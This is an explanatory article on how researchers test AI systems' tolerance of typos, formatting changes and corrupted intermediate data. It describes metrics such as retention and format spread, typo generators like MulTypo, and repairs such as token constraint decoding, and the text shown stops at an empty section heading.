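# Testing how AI systems tolerate typos, malformed data and corrupted intermediate outputs

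## What a corruption test measures and where errors enter a system

A corruption test measures how well an AI system handles damaged data. A tester runs the system on a set of clean items, damages the same items in a controlled way, runs the system again and compares the scores. The items can be questions, scanned pages, database records or the replies that a software tool sends back to a language model. The damage imitates accidents such as typos, blurred scans and renamed database columns. Most benchmarks, the standard task sets developers use to compare systems, contain only clean data, so a good benchmark score doesn't show how well a system will handle the flawed data found in an ordinary office.

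### The same items, twice

A clean run uses undamaged material. A corruption is a controlled, accidental-looking change to an input, a record or something that one part of the system passes to another, and its severity is how strong that change is. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured severity by the typo rate, which is roughly the number of typos per hundred words. They gave 18 open language models the same tasks at rates of 0, 10, 40 and 70%. Models of the Qwen family scored over 50 on clean reading-comprehension questions and around 45 at the 10% rate. On school mathematics problems, their scores fell from around 40 on clean text to around 27 at the 70% rate. The questions were the same at every rate, so differences in question difficulty cannot explain the drops.

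Two numbers describe the loss. The absolute drop is the clean score minus the corrupted score, and retention is the corrupted score divided by the clean score. A system that answers 80% of the items correctly in the clean run and 60% in the corrupted run has an absolute drop of 20 percentage points and a retention of 0.75. The Qwen models lost about 13 points on mathematics, a retention of roughly 0.68. Some benchmarks instead report one minus retention, so a lower figure is better. *BRUCE* (2026), a test of models that reason about scientific images, uses this measure, which would be 0.25 for the example system.

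Neither number is very informative without the clean score. A system that falls from 40% to 36% has a drop of 4 points and a retention of 0.90. It does better than the first system on both measures but still gets far more items wrong. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) reports an example with image classifiers. The ABMIL model had the highest retention under common corruptions, 0.96 against 0.92 for the ZACH-ViT model, but its clean score was lower on most of the datasets.

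A second fault-free run is usually worth doing, because language models choose their words partly at random. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested agents, which are language models that act through software tools, and found that two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. A tester who assumed that runs repeat exactly would have blamed the faults for differences due to chance.

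A run without the material can be just as informative. *RAGStress* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026) studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers from passages that a search step fetches from a document store. A small model answered 42.3% of multiple-choice exam questions correctly from memory, 98.6% with clean documents, and 27% with documents in which a plausible wrong answer had replaced the right one. Comparing only the two runs with documents would show a drop of about 72 points but miss the more useful finding that the model did better with no documents than with corrupted ones.

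### An invoice system and its four weak places

In an automated system for paying suppliers, for example, a scanner makes an image of a paper invoice, and optical character recognition (OCR) software converts the image into machine-readable text. An extraction program turns the text into a record with agreed fields for the supplier, invoice number, date and total. A language model compares the record with the original order and decides whether to pay. If it approves the payment, it makes a tool call, a structured request to another program, which sends the money.

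Damage can get in at four places.

| Place | What it might look like on an invoice |
|---|---|
| Typed text | A clerk mistypes a word in a note to the language model |
| Formatting | The total appears as 1.250,00 instead of 1,250.00, or the columns change order |
| Records | The due date is missing, the total arrives as text instead of a number, or a field has a new name |
| Intermediate outputs | OCR reads 1,250 as 7,250, a reasoning step adds the tax twice, or a supplier lookup returns the wrong bank account |

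An intermediate output is whatever one stage passes to the next. The categories overlap a little (a misread letter in OCR text can look just like a typing error), but their causes differ, and testers learn little about one cause from a test that imitates another. Typists hit neighbouring keys, OCR software confuses similar shapes, and databases have their own kinds of errors. *A Catalog of Data Errors* (2026) lists 35 for tables alone, grouped as missing, incorrect and redundant.

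Later stages of a system can also turn an obvious error into a plausible one. *From Pixels to Pairs* (Anvari, 2026) tested the first half of a system like this one by giving language models the same receipts and forms both as clean text and as OCR output. One receipt was dated 7/6/2016. The OCR software read this as "7/0z018", which the language model changed to 7/02/2018. A simple date check would have rejected the OCR string but accepted the model's version, which is a valid date but the wrong one. Across 347 receipts, this model, Qwen2.5-7B, found the right fields almost as often from OCR text as from clean text (99.4% against 99.5%), but the share of fields with exactly the right contents fell from 68.7% to 57.4%.

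### Silent and explicit errors

The receipt's date is a silent error, meaning a wrong result that looks valid and raises no warning. An explicit error is a failure that comes with a signal, such as an error message or a record that the next program cannot read.

*RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares how language models handle silent errors and open failures. The test uses logs of real e-commerce workflows, each stopped at a chosen step, with three versions of that step's result: the correct value, a plausible but wrong value in the proper format (the silent error), and an open failure. A model then has to finish the task. Across ten recent models, the silent error cut task success to about half its level with the correct value, and the models consistently handled the matched open failures better.

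Kraishan's agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and in 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. The second figure overstates their ability to detect wrong values, because they also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong. Compared with that baseline, explicit errors raised the reporting rate by about 65 points and silent errors by 32. The six models tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, are weaker than the best systems of late 2026, so the gap between the two kinds of error is more informative than the rates themselves. In the invoice system, a supplier database that times out is a nuisance, but one that returns last year's bank account can cause a payment to the wrong place.

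### Damage that destroys the answer

Some corrupted inputs still contain enough information to work out the correct answer, and others don't. If a smudge hides one digit of an invoice total, a system can recover the total by adding the line items. If coffee covers both the total and the line items, no system can tell how much the company owes, and the right response is to ask for another copy.

*Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction for each letter in damaged images of identity cards, invoices and prescriptions. Under its rules, a model should transcribe every letter a person could read, even if it is blurred, and leave a space for any letter that no person could read. Even a likely guess at an unreadable letter counts as a mistake.

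A test that scores recoverable and destroyed answers under one rule gives a number that is hard to use. Suppose the earlier fall from 80% to 60% came from a test of 100 items, and the corruption destroyed the answer on 15 of them. If the system got 12 of those 15 right in the clean run and none in the corrupted run, the destroyed items account for 12 of the 20 lost points. On the 85 items that remained answerable, the system went from 68 correct to 60, a retention of 0.88, compared with 0.75 for all 100 items. A single scoring rule also rewards guessing on destroyed items, because a guess will sometimes be marked correct and a request for a better scan never will.

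The remedy is to use changes that preserve the label, which is the recorded correct answer. *It's the Decoding Format, Not the Perturbation* (2026) defines these as changes after which the original question's true answer is still correct for the altered question. Zhao and colleagues left numbers unchanged, whether written as digits or words, so that a typo could not alter a calculation. *SwordBench* (2026) left out the highest severity level of a well-known image test because the damage often hid the object the model was supposed to recognise.

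Corruption meant to preserve an item's answer can still change it, so some researchers have people check. For *INFACT* (2026), a benchmark for models that take video as input, three annotators reviewed 200 corrupted items for each type of corruption. For the ordinary types, they found at least 98.5% still answerable, and at least 99.5% of those kept the same answer. Text changes can be less reliable. In *NLP Verification* (2024), annotators judged that only 85 to 88% of rule-based changes to sentences kept the label, so more than one item in ten was doubtful before any model was tested.

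Testers can still use destroyed items if they keep them separate from the rest. These items can test whether the system declines to answer, and they can serve as a control. *It's the Decoding Format, Not the Perturbation* deliberately removes the part of the image that holds the evidence, which should reduce the model's support for the correct answer. If support does not fall, the model was not relying on that evidence.

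Whether a system can recover the right answer also depends on what it can access. A language model can easily correct a wrong total in the extracted record if it can reopen the scan, but not if it sees only the record. Zhang and colleagues left the original tools available so that the model could fetch a value again if it seemed wrong.

Averaging results across different kinds of damage to the same evidence can be misleading. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026), a Llama model checked English claims with 80% accuracy on intact evidence. Accuracy fell to 55.79% when the testers deleted targeted parts of the evidence and to 22.11% when they edited it to mislead. The model retained 0.70 of its original accuracy in the first case and 0.28 in the second, and the mean of 0.49 describes neither. The lower figure is also ambiguous, because a model that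 faithfully follows misleading evidence will get the claim wrong.

### Accidents, attacks and training data

Corruption tests deal in accidents. A large neighbouring literature deals with adversaries, who search for the input that does the most harm. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, put the difference into two formulas. Let $f$ be a classifier, $x$ an image and $y$ its correct label. Corruption robustness is

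$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[P(f(c(x))=y)\right],$$

the chance of a correct answer averaged over a set $C$ of corruptions, each weighted by how often it occurs in the world. Adversarial robustness is often written as

$$\min_{\|\delta\|<b} P(f(x+\delta)=y),$$

the chance of a correct answer under the most damaging change $\delta$ that fits within a small budget $b$. The first is an average and the second is a minimum, and they can be far apart for one and the same model. ZACH-ViT kept 0.92 of its clean performance under common corruptions, but only 0.23 and 0.18 under two standard attacks.

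Someone testing for accidental damage may still want a pessimistic figure. They can use worst-case retention, the lowest retention across all the corruptions and severities tested. This figure covers only a fixed list of conditions, and the tester does not search for worse ones.

Some tests fall between accidental and adversarial corruption. For *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) took their categories of noise from logs of real users and tools, then tuned the instructions of their noise generator to hurt a reference agent as much as possible while keeping every task solvable. With noise in the tool results, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on one set of conversational tasks fell from 0.81 to 0.61, a retention of 0.75. Because the noise was optimised to be harmful, this figure is not a forecast of performance in ordinary use.

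A corruption test damages the inputs a system receives after training, not its training data. Training still affects the results. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, found that small models trained only on clean sequences could repair damaged inputs, and that further training on moderately corrupted text made the models they studied more tolerant. Researchers can cheat or mislead themselves by training a model on the same corruptions used in the test, because it may then do well on those and no better on others. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore discouraged training on their test corruptions and asked researchers who did so to say it clearly.

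### From photographs to agents

Researchers were deliberately corrupting test data well before language models existed. Hartley and Crumpton's *Quality of OCR for Degraded Text Images* added controlled noise to perfect documents to predict how many errors OCR would make. Later tests copied the approach of an image recognition paper, Hendrycks and Dietterich's *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), and the 2019 paper that replaced it. Their dataset, ImageNet-C, applies 15 types of corruption, such as fog, motion blur and sensor noise, at five severities each, and they combined the 75 results into one figure, the mean corruption error. They also found that between AlexNet and ResNet-50, two landmark image classifiers, the error rate on clean photographs fell from 43.5% to 23.9% while the extra error caused by corruption hardly improved,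 which is a good reason to measure tolerance separately.

*RoDLA* (2024) applied the grid to document pages, with 12 types of damage at three levels and 450,000 images. Yang and colleagues used four types and three levels on a document store. Severity also became less precisely defined. A typo rate is a number, but the levels in *RAGStress* ("subtle", "moderate" and "obvious") are instructions to the language model that wrote the damaged documents. Yang and colleagues did not assume that harm would rise steadily from one level to the next.

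Testing agents required a bigger change. A photograph is given to a model once, but an agent's run has many steps, and a fault at an early step can alter all the later ones. Testers of agents therefore borrowed fault injection from engineering, which means deliberately introducing a fault at a chosen point to see how the rest of the system responds. But the agent may never reach that point. In Kraishan's experiment, the fault that removed a tool took effect in only 71% of its trials, because in the rest the agent never called that tool. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by starting every model from the same recorded history, which already contained the damaged result.

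## Generating realistic typos and measuring their effect

When a typist's finger slips, it usually hits a neighboring key, so changing letters at random, the easiest way to add typos to a test, doesn't produce realistic ones. A model that performs badly on random changes may perform well on the mistakes its users make. Zhao and colleagues therefore wrote MulTypo, a typo generator that imitates slips on a physical keyboard, and used it in the test of 18 open models described earlier. It covers 12 languages, each with its own keyboard layout, and is publicly available as a Python package.

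### How MulTypo makes a typo

MulTypo takes a text and a typo rate, multiplies the rate by the number of words, and rounds the result to get the number of typos. "The supplier delivered three boxes on Monday morning" has eight words, so a rate of 40% gives 3.2, which rounds to three typos. Because of rounding, a short text may get no typos, as happens with a four-word question at a rate of 10%. Testers should therefore count the typos inserted rather than rely on the rate.

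Next, the program picks a word. It skips one-letter words and any word that contains a number, so it cannot pick "three". Each remaining word $w$, with length $|w|$, has the probability

$$P(w)=\frac{\sqrt{|w|}}{\sum_{v}\sqrt{|v|}},$$

where the sum runs over all the words the program may pick. Long words attract more typos, but the square root softens the effect. "Delivered", with nine letters, has an 18% chance and "on", with two, has 9%. Without the square root, "delivered" would be four and a half times as likely as "on" instead of about twice.

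Suppose the program picks "delivered" and must then choose a position in the word for the typo. The first letter has a weight of 0, the second 0.1 and the last 0.2, and the weights in between rise evenly. The first *d* therefore never changes, and the final *d* is twice as likely to change as the second letter, *e*. Zhao and colleagues took this pattern from earlier research on spelling, which found that people rarely get the first letter of a word wrong.

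Finally, the program draws one of four operations.

| Operation | Chance | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 28.25% | A neighbouring key replaces the letter | delivered → deliveted |
| Deletion | 28.25% | The letter disappears | supplier → suppier |
| Transposition | 28.25% | Two adjacent letters change places | morning → monring |
| Insertion | 15.25% | A neighbouring key adds a letter after the right one | boxes → boxers |

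A neighbour is the key immediately to the left or right in the same row, so an *r* on an English keyboard can become *e* or *t* but not *f*. Transpositions tend to happen when a typist's hands get out of sync, so MulTypo swaps only letters that different hands type. It can turn "morning" into "monring", because the left hand types *r* and the right hand types *n*, but not into "mornnig", because the right hand types both *i* and *n*.

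After each typo, the program halves the weight of the affected word, which cuts the chance of picking "delivered" from 18% to about 10% in the next round. A word can still get more than one typo, so a rate of 70% does not mean that 70% of the words are wrong. The program also stops a new typo from undoing an old one. The first three operations in the table turn the sentence into "The suppier deliveted three boxes on Monday monring".

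The insertion in the table produces "boxers", which is a real word, so a model that reads it as written hasn't made an error. The published algorithm has no dictionary check, so testers should look through a sample of its output for typos that change the meaning. MulTypo also leaves out touchscreens, where autocorrect adds its own errors, and languages such as Chinese, whose users type a pronunciation and then choose a character.

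### How human the typos look

Zhao and colleagues showed each participant 30 sentences with typos, 15 from MulTypo and 15 from a naive generator that used the same four operations but ignored the keyboard layout, and asked them to mark each one natural or unnatural. English readers marked an average of 10.0 of the 15 MulTypo sentences as natural, compared with 4.8 of the naive ones. MulTypo scored significantly higher in all 12 languages except Arabic, where the naive typos scored slightly higher. The evidence is weaker for Armenian, Bengali and Georgian, because more than half of those participants had only a basic knowledge of the language.

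English readers still rejected a third of MulTypo's sentences, probably because of the high typo rates. Two thirds of the sentences had rates of 40 or 70%, and people found the typos less natural as the rate rose. Even 10% is higher than normal. *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, 2026) cites earlier work suggesting that roughly 14% of health search queries contain a typo, whereas at MulTypo's 10% rate, every ten-word query would contain one. The 40 and 70% rates are best treated as stress tests, which can show where a system fails but not how well it will work in ordinary use.

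Models also performed better with MulTypo's errors than with naive ones. For Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the difference was significant at every typo rate in reading comprehension and mathematics, but at no rate in logical inference or exam questions. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because the models' training data already contained human typos, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

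They also ran Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, on typos taken from Wikipedia's edit history. The table gives its scores in four languages.

| Task | MulTypo 10% | MulTypo 40% | MulTypo 70% | Naive 70% | Wikipedia 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 55.8 | 49.3 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 38.8 |
| Reading comprehension | 76.6 | 64.9 | 61.9 | 56.2 | 52.7 |
| Exam questions | 43.4 | 37.5 | 31.3 | 30.6 | 30.5 |
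| School mathematics | 53.8 | 42.7 | 38.8 | 12.0 | 16.4 |
| Translation | 35.4 | 31.4 | 29.7 | 24.2 | 22.5 |

The choice of typo generator can affect results more than the typo rate. In mathematics, raising the rate from 10% to 70% with MulTypo lowered Gemma's score by 15 points, and switching from MulTypo to naive typos at 70% lowered it by another 27.

In Zhao and colleagues' tests, MulTypo was usually milder than both the naive typos and the Wikipedia errors. Gemma scored highest on MulTypo in 12 of the 15 comparisons, which covered five tasks and three typo rates. This conflicts with their conclusion that the harm from MulTypo generally lies between that of the other two. Some of the gap may come from the Wikipedia set, which includes words replaced by others with a different meaning. Still, a tester who uses only MulTypo may somewhat overestimate a model's tolerance of typos.

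### Losses by task, size and language

The main experiment used three sizes of model from each of three families, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2. Each model had a base version and a version trained further to follow instructions. The experiment added typos to the test material but not to the task instructions. Every prompt also contained three worked examples, with typos in the questions but not in the answers.

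Typos did the least harm to logical inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The Qwen models' scores barely changed at the 10% rate, and even the OLMo models, trained mostly on English, lost fewer than 10 points at 70%. Mathematics scores fell the most. The instruction-trained Gemma models dropped from around 48 to 33 at the 40% rate, a retention of about 0.69. A model can often judge an inference from the gist, but to solve a word problem it has to know exactly who has how many of each item, and one misreading carries through every later step.

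Guessing explains part of this contrast. Logical inference has three possible answers, so random guessing would score about 33%. Gemma 3 4B scored 43.2 at the 70% rate, only ten points above that. Between the 10 and 70% rates, it lost more than half of its lead over guessing, although its raw score fell by less than a quarter. In mathematics, guessing scores close to zero, so scores can fall much further.

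Zhao and colleagues also tested harder mathematics, giving three Qwen3 models 60 competition problems in each of five languages. Accuracy again generally fell as the typo rate rose. With so few problems, a single answer changes a score by 1.7 points, so small differences between models or languages mean little.

Their claim that model size does not guarantee robustness needs more care, because at the 10% typo rate the relative losses they report shrink as models get larger in two of the three families. The absolute losses below are calculated from their reported scores and percentages.

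| Family | Relative loss: small, medium, large | Absolute loss in points: small, medium, large |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 9.9%, 5.7%, 3.7% | 2.4, 2.9, 2.3 |
| OLMo | 9.5%, 7.9%, 4.3% | 1.7, 2.5, 1.7 |
| Qwen | 5.7%, 8.2%, 5.7% | 1.7, 4.0, 2.8 |

The large Gemma model kept 96% of its clean score and the small one 90%, but both lost a little over 2 points. The large model's relative loss is smaller mostly because its clean score is much higher (about 61 against 24). Greater size therefore helped Gemma keep a larger share of its score but hardly reduced the number of extra items it got wrong. Qwen shows no steady improvement with size on either measure. These results cover only models with at most 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so they are weak evidence about the largest systems.

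Losses also varied by language. At the 10% rate, Bengali scores fell by 10.6% for Gemma and 17.5% for Qwen, while English scores rose by 2.0% for Gemma and fell by 5.6% for Qwen. Russian is well represented in training data, but its scores fell by 11.9% for Gemma and 15.8% for OLMo. Zhao and colleagues attribute the pattern to the amount of training data and to familiarity with the Latin script. The comparison isn't quite fair because the languages were not all tested on the same tasks. For example, Gemma's Greek scores barely fell, but there was no mathematics test in Greek.

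### What a typo does to the tokens

A language model receives text as a series of numbers. Software called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed list of common strings, and gives the model a number for each one. A common word usually has its own token, but a misspelled word usually doesn't, so the tokenizer assembles it from fragments. "Delivered" might reach the model as one token and "deliveted" as three, perhaps "del", "iv" and "eted", though the split differs from model to model. One wrong letter can therefore replace a number that appeared often in the model's training data with three that rarely occur together. The model then has to infer the intended word from context.

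Researchers often explain typo-related errors by pointing to disturbed token boundaries, but the evidence for this is limited. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) say in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* that typos disturb these boundaries, but they did not count tokens or compare typos that split a word with typos that don't.

*Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on prompts with irregular spacing, such as an extra space after "Answer:". Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, fell from 62.08% to 34.31% on common-sense questions, and Gemma 3 1B fell from 42.99% to zero. No words were misspelled, and most people would never notice the change. Random guessing on multiple-choice questions would score above zero, so Gemma had probably stopped giving its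 answers in the exact form the scoring required, which is a different failure from misunderstanding the questions.

Other results suggest that broken tokens alone are not enough to make a model fail. *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation* reports that many models kept notable performance when the letters in nearly every word were shuffled so much that people could hardly read the text. They also coped with invisible characters that outnumbered the visible ones several times over. Both changes should break up the usual tokens.

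A tester can easily check the explanation on their own system by recording how many tokens each misspelled word produces. They can then compare the error rate for typos that increase the token count with the rate for typos that leave it unchanged.

### Typos in non-native English

People writing in a second language make typos, and their grammar and vocabulary may also differ from a benchmark's. Liu and colleagues studied the two together. They used a rewriting tool, Trans-EnV, to turn standard English questions into the English of beginners with eight different first languages, and then added typos with MulTypo. They tested each model on every task in both standard and beginner's English, with and without typos.

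The models included ChatGPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, which are older than the strongest systems of late 2026 but far more capable than the models in the MulTypo study. On exam questions in standard English, ChatGPT-5.2 scored 85.7% without typos, 84.9% at a 10% typo rate and 80.8% at 70%. The next table shows retention at the 70% rate, calculated from the reported scores. Instruction following means obeying requirements that a program can check. The last column is based on how often a judge model preferred the model's answer to a reference answer.

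| Model | Exam questions | Instruction following | Preferred answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

Typos barely lowered ChatGPT-5.2's score when a judge compared whole answers, but they cut it by a third when the model had to follow precise instructions. On those instructions, it kept a smaller share of its score than a 7-billion-parameter model did. Some of that loss may come from how the answers are checked. If a prompt asks for a particular word and that word contains a typo, a model that copies the misspelling fails the check. A model may also fail if it corrects a misspelling in text it was supposed to repeat.

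To see whether the two kinds of damage compound each other, Liu and colleagues calculated

$$\delta=(\Delta_{\text{ESL}}+\Delta_{\text{typo}})-\Delta_{\text{both}},$$

where each $\Delta$ is an absolute drop from standard English without typos and ESL stands for English as a second language. A positive $\delta$ means that the two together do less harm than their separate drops would suggest, and a negative $\delta$ means they do more. On school mathematics the average was close to zero. On open-ended conversation, which a judge model graded, ChatGPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 both had negative values, so tests of each kind of damage alone would have underestimated the loss.

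The exam results need checking against the underlying scores. Liu and colleagues report a $\delta$ of about 0.108, or nearly 11 percentage points, for ChatGPT-5.2, but their accuracy figures give a value close to zero. For a writer whose first language is Arabic, beginner's English lowers accuracy by 16.9 points and typos at the 70% rate lower it by 4.9. These add up to 21.8 points, and the two together lower accuracy by 21.6. Llama-3-8B's clean score is also strange. It is exactly the same as Qwen's, at 69.2%, and accuracy then falls by 10.5 points at the 10% typo rate, while the same typos in beginner's English lower it by about 1 point. An error in that clean score would explain both the model's poor retention and its large $\delta$.

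Beginner's English lowered exam scores more than even the heaviest typos did, with ChatGPT-5.2 dropping between 12 and 17 points. Liu and colleagues chose the beginner level partly to make the effect as visible as possible. A university-level question rewritten in beginner's vocabulary may lose a technical term that the answer depends on, so some of the drop could come from missing information rather than unfamiliar grammar.

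### Imperfect health questions

Joshi tested a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, a smaller language model trained on medical text. All three classified short messages by emotion and medical abstracts by disease. The GPT and Llama models also answered questions about patients' notes. Joshi damaged the texts with typos, homophones (such as "decease" for "disease") and missing words, each at three levels.

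Performance improved or fell by less than 5% in 151 of 270 results. The 270 results include each run several times, once for every scoring measure. The breakdown by type of damage counts each condition once, which leaves 72.

| Damage | Improved | Fell by less than 5% | Fell by 5 to 50% | Fell by more than 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Homophones | 1 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| Missing words | 0 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

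Missing words did the most harm, which makes sense because a model can often repair a misspelled word but has to guess a missing one. Typos never halved a score, but they lowered scores by more than 5% in 9 of 24 conditions, which could matter a good deal in a medical setting.

The improvements are less encouraging than they sound. One abstract described cancer of the gallbladder, and its recorded category was digestive disease. The model chose the category for tumours, which was reasonable but counted as wrong. When typos damaged words such as "carcinoma" and "cancer", the model switched to digestive disease and was marked correct. The score rose because the typos hid an important fact and the test accepted only one of two sensible answers. A tester who sees scores rise under corruption should read the items that changed before calling the system robust.

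### Why a 2024 study found so little harm

Singh, Singh and Vatsal (2024), in *Robustness of LLMs to Perturbations in Text*, concluded that generative models are quite robust to common noise. Their main test compared the embedding of each clean text, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, with the embedding of its damaged version. The measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, so the test didn't show whether models got answers right. On learners' essays, GPT's similarity fell from 0.98 with one type of damage to 0.91 with five.

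High embedding similarity does not guarantee a correct answer. Two versions of a word problem can have almost the same embedding even if the typo is in the one word that determines the calculation. Some of the corruptions replaced words with their antonyms, which changes the meaning, so a similarity score that hardly moves may be missing important differences. GPT's embeddings also came from text-embedding-ada-002, which produces embeddings and does not answer questions.

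The rate of damage was also well below MulTypo's 40 and 70%. Singh and colleagues discarded any text whose overlap with the original fell below 0.7, where overlap is the number of distinct words the two versions share divided by the number that appear in either. If every damaged word becomes a new string, damaging a share $r$ of the words gives an overlap of $(1-r)/(1+r)$, which drops below 0.7 once $r$ passes about 18%.

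Not all the models did well. Llama's similarity on the learners' essays was 0.50 with one type of damage and 0.32 with five, and on a set of short learner sentences it never exceeded 0.11. Singh and colleagues suspected that Llama struggled with very short inputs, and its similarity rose by 54% when they joined up to ten sentences. BERT, an older model that doesn't generate text, did about as well as GPT, which weakens the case that generative models are especially robust.

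Much of the disagreement with the later studies disappears when the conditions match. Strong models lose little at low typo rates on tasks that depend on the gist. ChatGPT-5.2, for example, lost less than a point on exam questions at the 10% rate. Losses are large with small models, high typo rates, and tasks such as mathematics or precise instructions, where one misread word can ruin the answer. Any description of a model as robust to typos should include the typo rate and the task.

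### Repairs and their measured gains

One repair is to have a language model correct the text before another step uses it. Singh and colleagues asked GPT-4 to fix learners' sentences while changing as little as possible. It scored 64.9 on one standard test of grammar correction, just above the previous best of 64.7, and 59.6 on another, where systems trained for the purpose reached 75.9. Three annotators compared 200 of its corrections with human ones and preferred GPT-4's in 73% of judgements on the first test and 68% on the second. These figures measure the quality of the corrections, not how many more questions a model answers correctly after reading the corrected text.

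Rewriting can also introduce errors. One learner wrote the foreign words "frigo" and "amianto", and GPT-4 translated them into "fridge" and "asbestos" without being asked. That may be harmless in an essay, but the same behavior could alter a supplier's name or a product code on an invoice. A test of rewriting should therefore include clean inputs, to catch errors it introduces, and should compare names, codes and numbers before and after.

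Showing the model more examples does not help. Zhao and colleagues tried prompts with zero, one, three and five worked examples, and the gap between scores on clean and damaged inputs hardly changed.

Another repair leaves the input alone and limits what the model can output. A model chooses each token by giving every token in its vocabulary a probability. In token constraint decoding, which Yao and colleagues propose, the tester lists the allowed tokens, for instance the letters A to D, and the method subtracts a penalty from all the others:

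$$\tilde p_i = p_i-(1-m_i)\gamma.$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$, $m_i$ is 1 if the token is allowed and 0 if it isn't, and $\gamma$ is the penalty. The method adds up the adjusted scores over the decoding steps and picks the highest total. Suppose in a single step a model gives "The" a probability of 0.5, "B" 0.3 and "C" 0.1. Without a penalty, "The" has the highest score, and a scoring program that accepts only a letter would mark the answer wrong. With a penalty of 0.4, the score for "The" drops to 0.1 and the method picks "B". At a penalty of 1, no forbidden token can score higher than an allowed one.

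The method worked best with a prompt that specified which answers the model could give. On the common-sense questions with irregular spacing, the combination raised Llama 3.2 3B's score from 34.31% to 56.09%, recovering 78% of the loss. Gemma 3 1B rose from zero to over 40% on the same questions, close to its score on clean input, and from zero to 39.02% on exam questions. The prompt alone was not enough to restore performance.

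These gains come from repairing the form of the answer. If a typo makes the model rank "C" highest when the correct answer is "B", the constraint will still return "C". Yao and colleagues tested spacing errors rather than misspelled words, on models of up to about 8 billion parameters. The method needs a short list of possible answers, so it suits multiple-choice questions or a decision to pay or reject an invoice, but not a written explanation.

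A system that can't repair an input may still detect that its answer is unreliable. *DisCal* (2026) estimates a model's confidence on mathematics problems with character-level noise, using the spread of the model's answers and the probabilities it assigns. It cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy by up to 39.21% compared with existing methods. This doesn't change the answers, but better confidence estimates let a system send its least certain answers to a person.

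## Testing tolerance of formatting changes

Formatting noise changes the layout of a prompt but not its words or meaning. It includes extra spaces and line breaks, different punctuation between fields, capital letters in field labels, and switches between plain text and a data format such as JSON or YAML. People introduce it when they paste a question from a spreadsheet or tidy up a prompt template. Yao and colleagues found in their test that irregular spacing alone can sharply lower a small model's score.

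### One question in four layouts

These four prompts contain the same question and the same options.

```
Question: Which metal is liquid at room temperature?
A) Iron
B) Mercury
C) Copper
```

```
QUESTION - Which metal is liquid at room temperature? || [1] Iron || [2] Mercury || [3] Copper
```

```
{"question": "Which metal is liquid at room temperature?",
 "options": {"A": "Iron", "B": "Mercury", "C": "Copper"}}
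```

```
question: Which metal is liquid at room temperature?
options:
  A: Iron
  B: Mercury
  C: Copper
```

The rest of the test has to match the layout. The second prompt numbers its options, so an instruction to answer with a letter must change, and the answer key must change from B to 2. Any worked examples need the new layout too.

Some changes that seem to affect only formatting also alter the meaning. For example, changing the indentation can change what a Python program does, and converting text to lower case turns "US" into "us". Changing only the template around each item, not the item's own text, is safer.

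### Measuring the spread

The usual measure comes from Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They ran the same items in several formats and calculated the spread, which is the gap between the best and the worst accuracy:

$$\text{spread}=\max_i a_i-\min_i a_i,$$

where $a_i$ is the accuracy with format $i$.

The tester first lists the parts of the template that can vary and the choices for each. Sclar and colleagues allowed four ways of capitalising a label, four kinds of gap and six numbering styles, which make 96 combinations before any choice of bracket or separator. They also wrote rules to exclude layouts that nobody would use, such as a line break after every label when the fields share a line. The tester then draws formats at random, runs every test item in each format, and reports the mean accuracy,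 the spread and the number of formats.

Testing more formats can widen the spread in scores but never narrow it. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 formats to 20 would widen it by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks. The mean doesn't systematically rise or fall as formats are added, and it is a better guide to the score someone can expect with an arbitrary format.

Changing one formatting feature at a time and keeping whatever helps is a poor substitute for randomly sampling formats. When Sclar and colleagues made two small formatting changes in a row, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in about a third of cases, as expected by chance.

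When the LLaMA-2 and Falcon models were tested with ten formats on each of 53 classification tasks, the median spread in scores across formats was 7.5 points, and several tasks had spreads above 70. The spread persisted with larger models, more worked examples and training to follow instructions. These scores came from probability ranking, which selects the valid answer the model gives the highest probability, even if the model would have written something else.

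Testing 320 formats on every item of a 2,500-item task takes 800,000 runs. Sclar and colleagues' program, FormatSpread, avoids most of these runs by testing small batches of items and giving each new batch to a format that currently looks likely to be the best. Halfway through its budget, it starts searching for the worst format instead. With 5% of the runs, it estimated the spread, which is the gap between the best and worst formats' scores, to within 2 points. On GPT-3.5, it found a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56, at an average cost of less than $10 per task.

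### Two models that swap places

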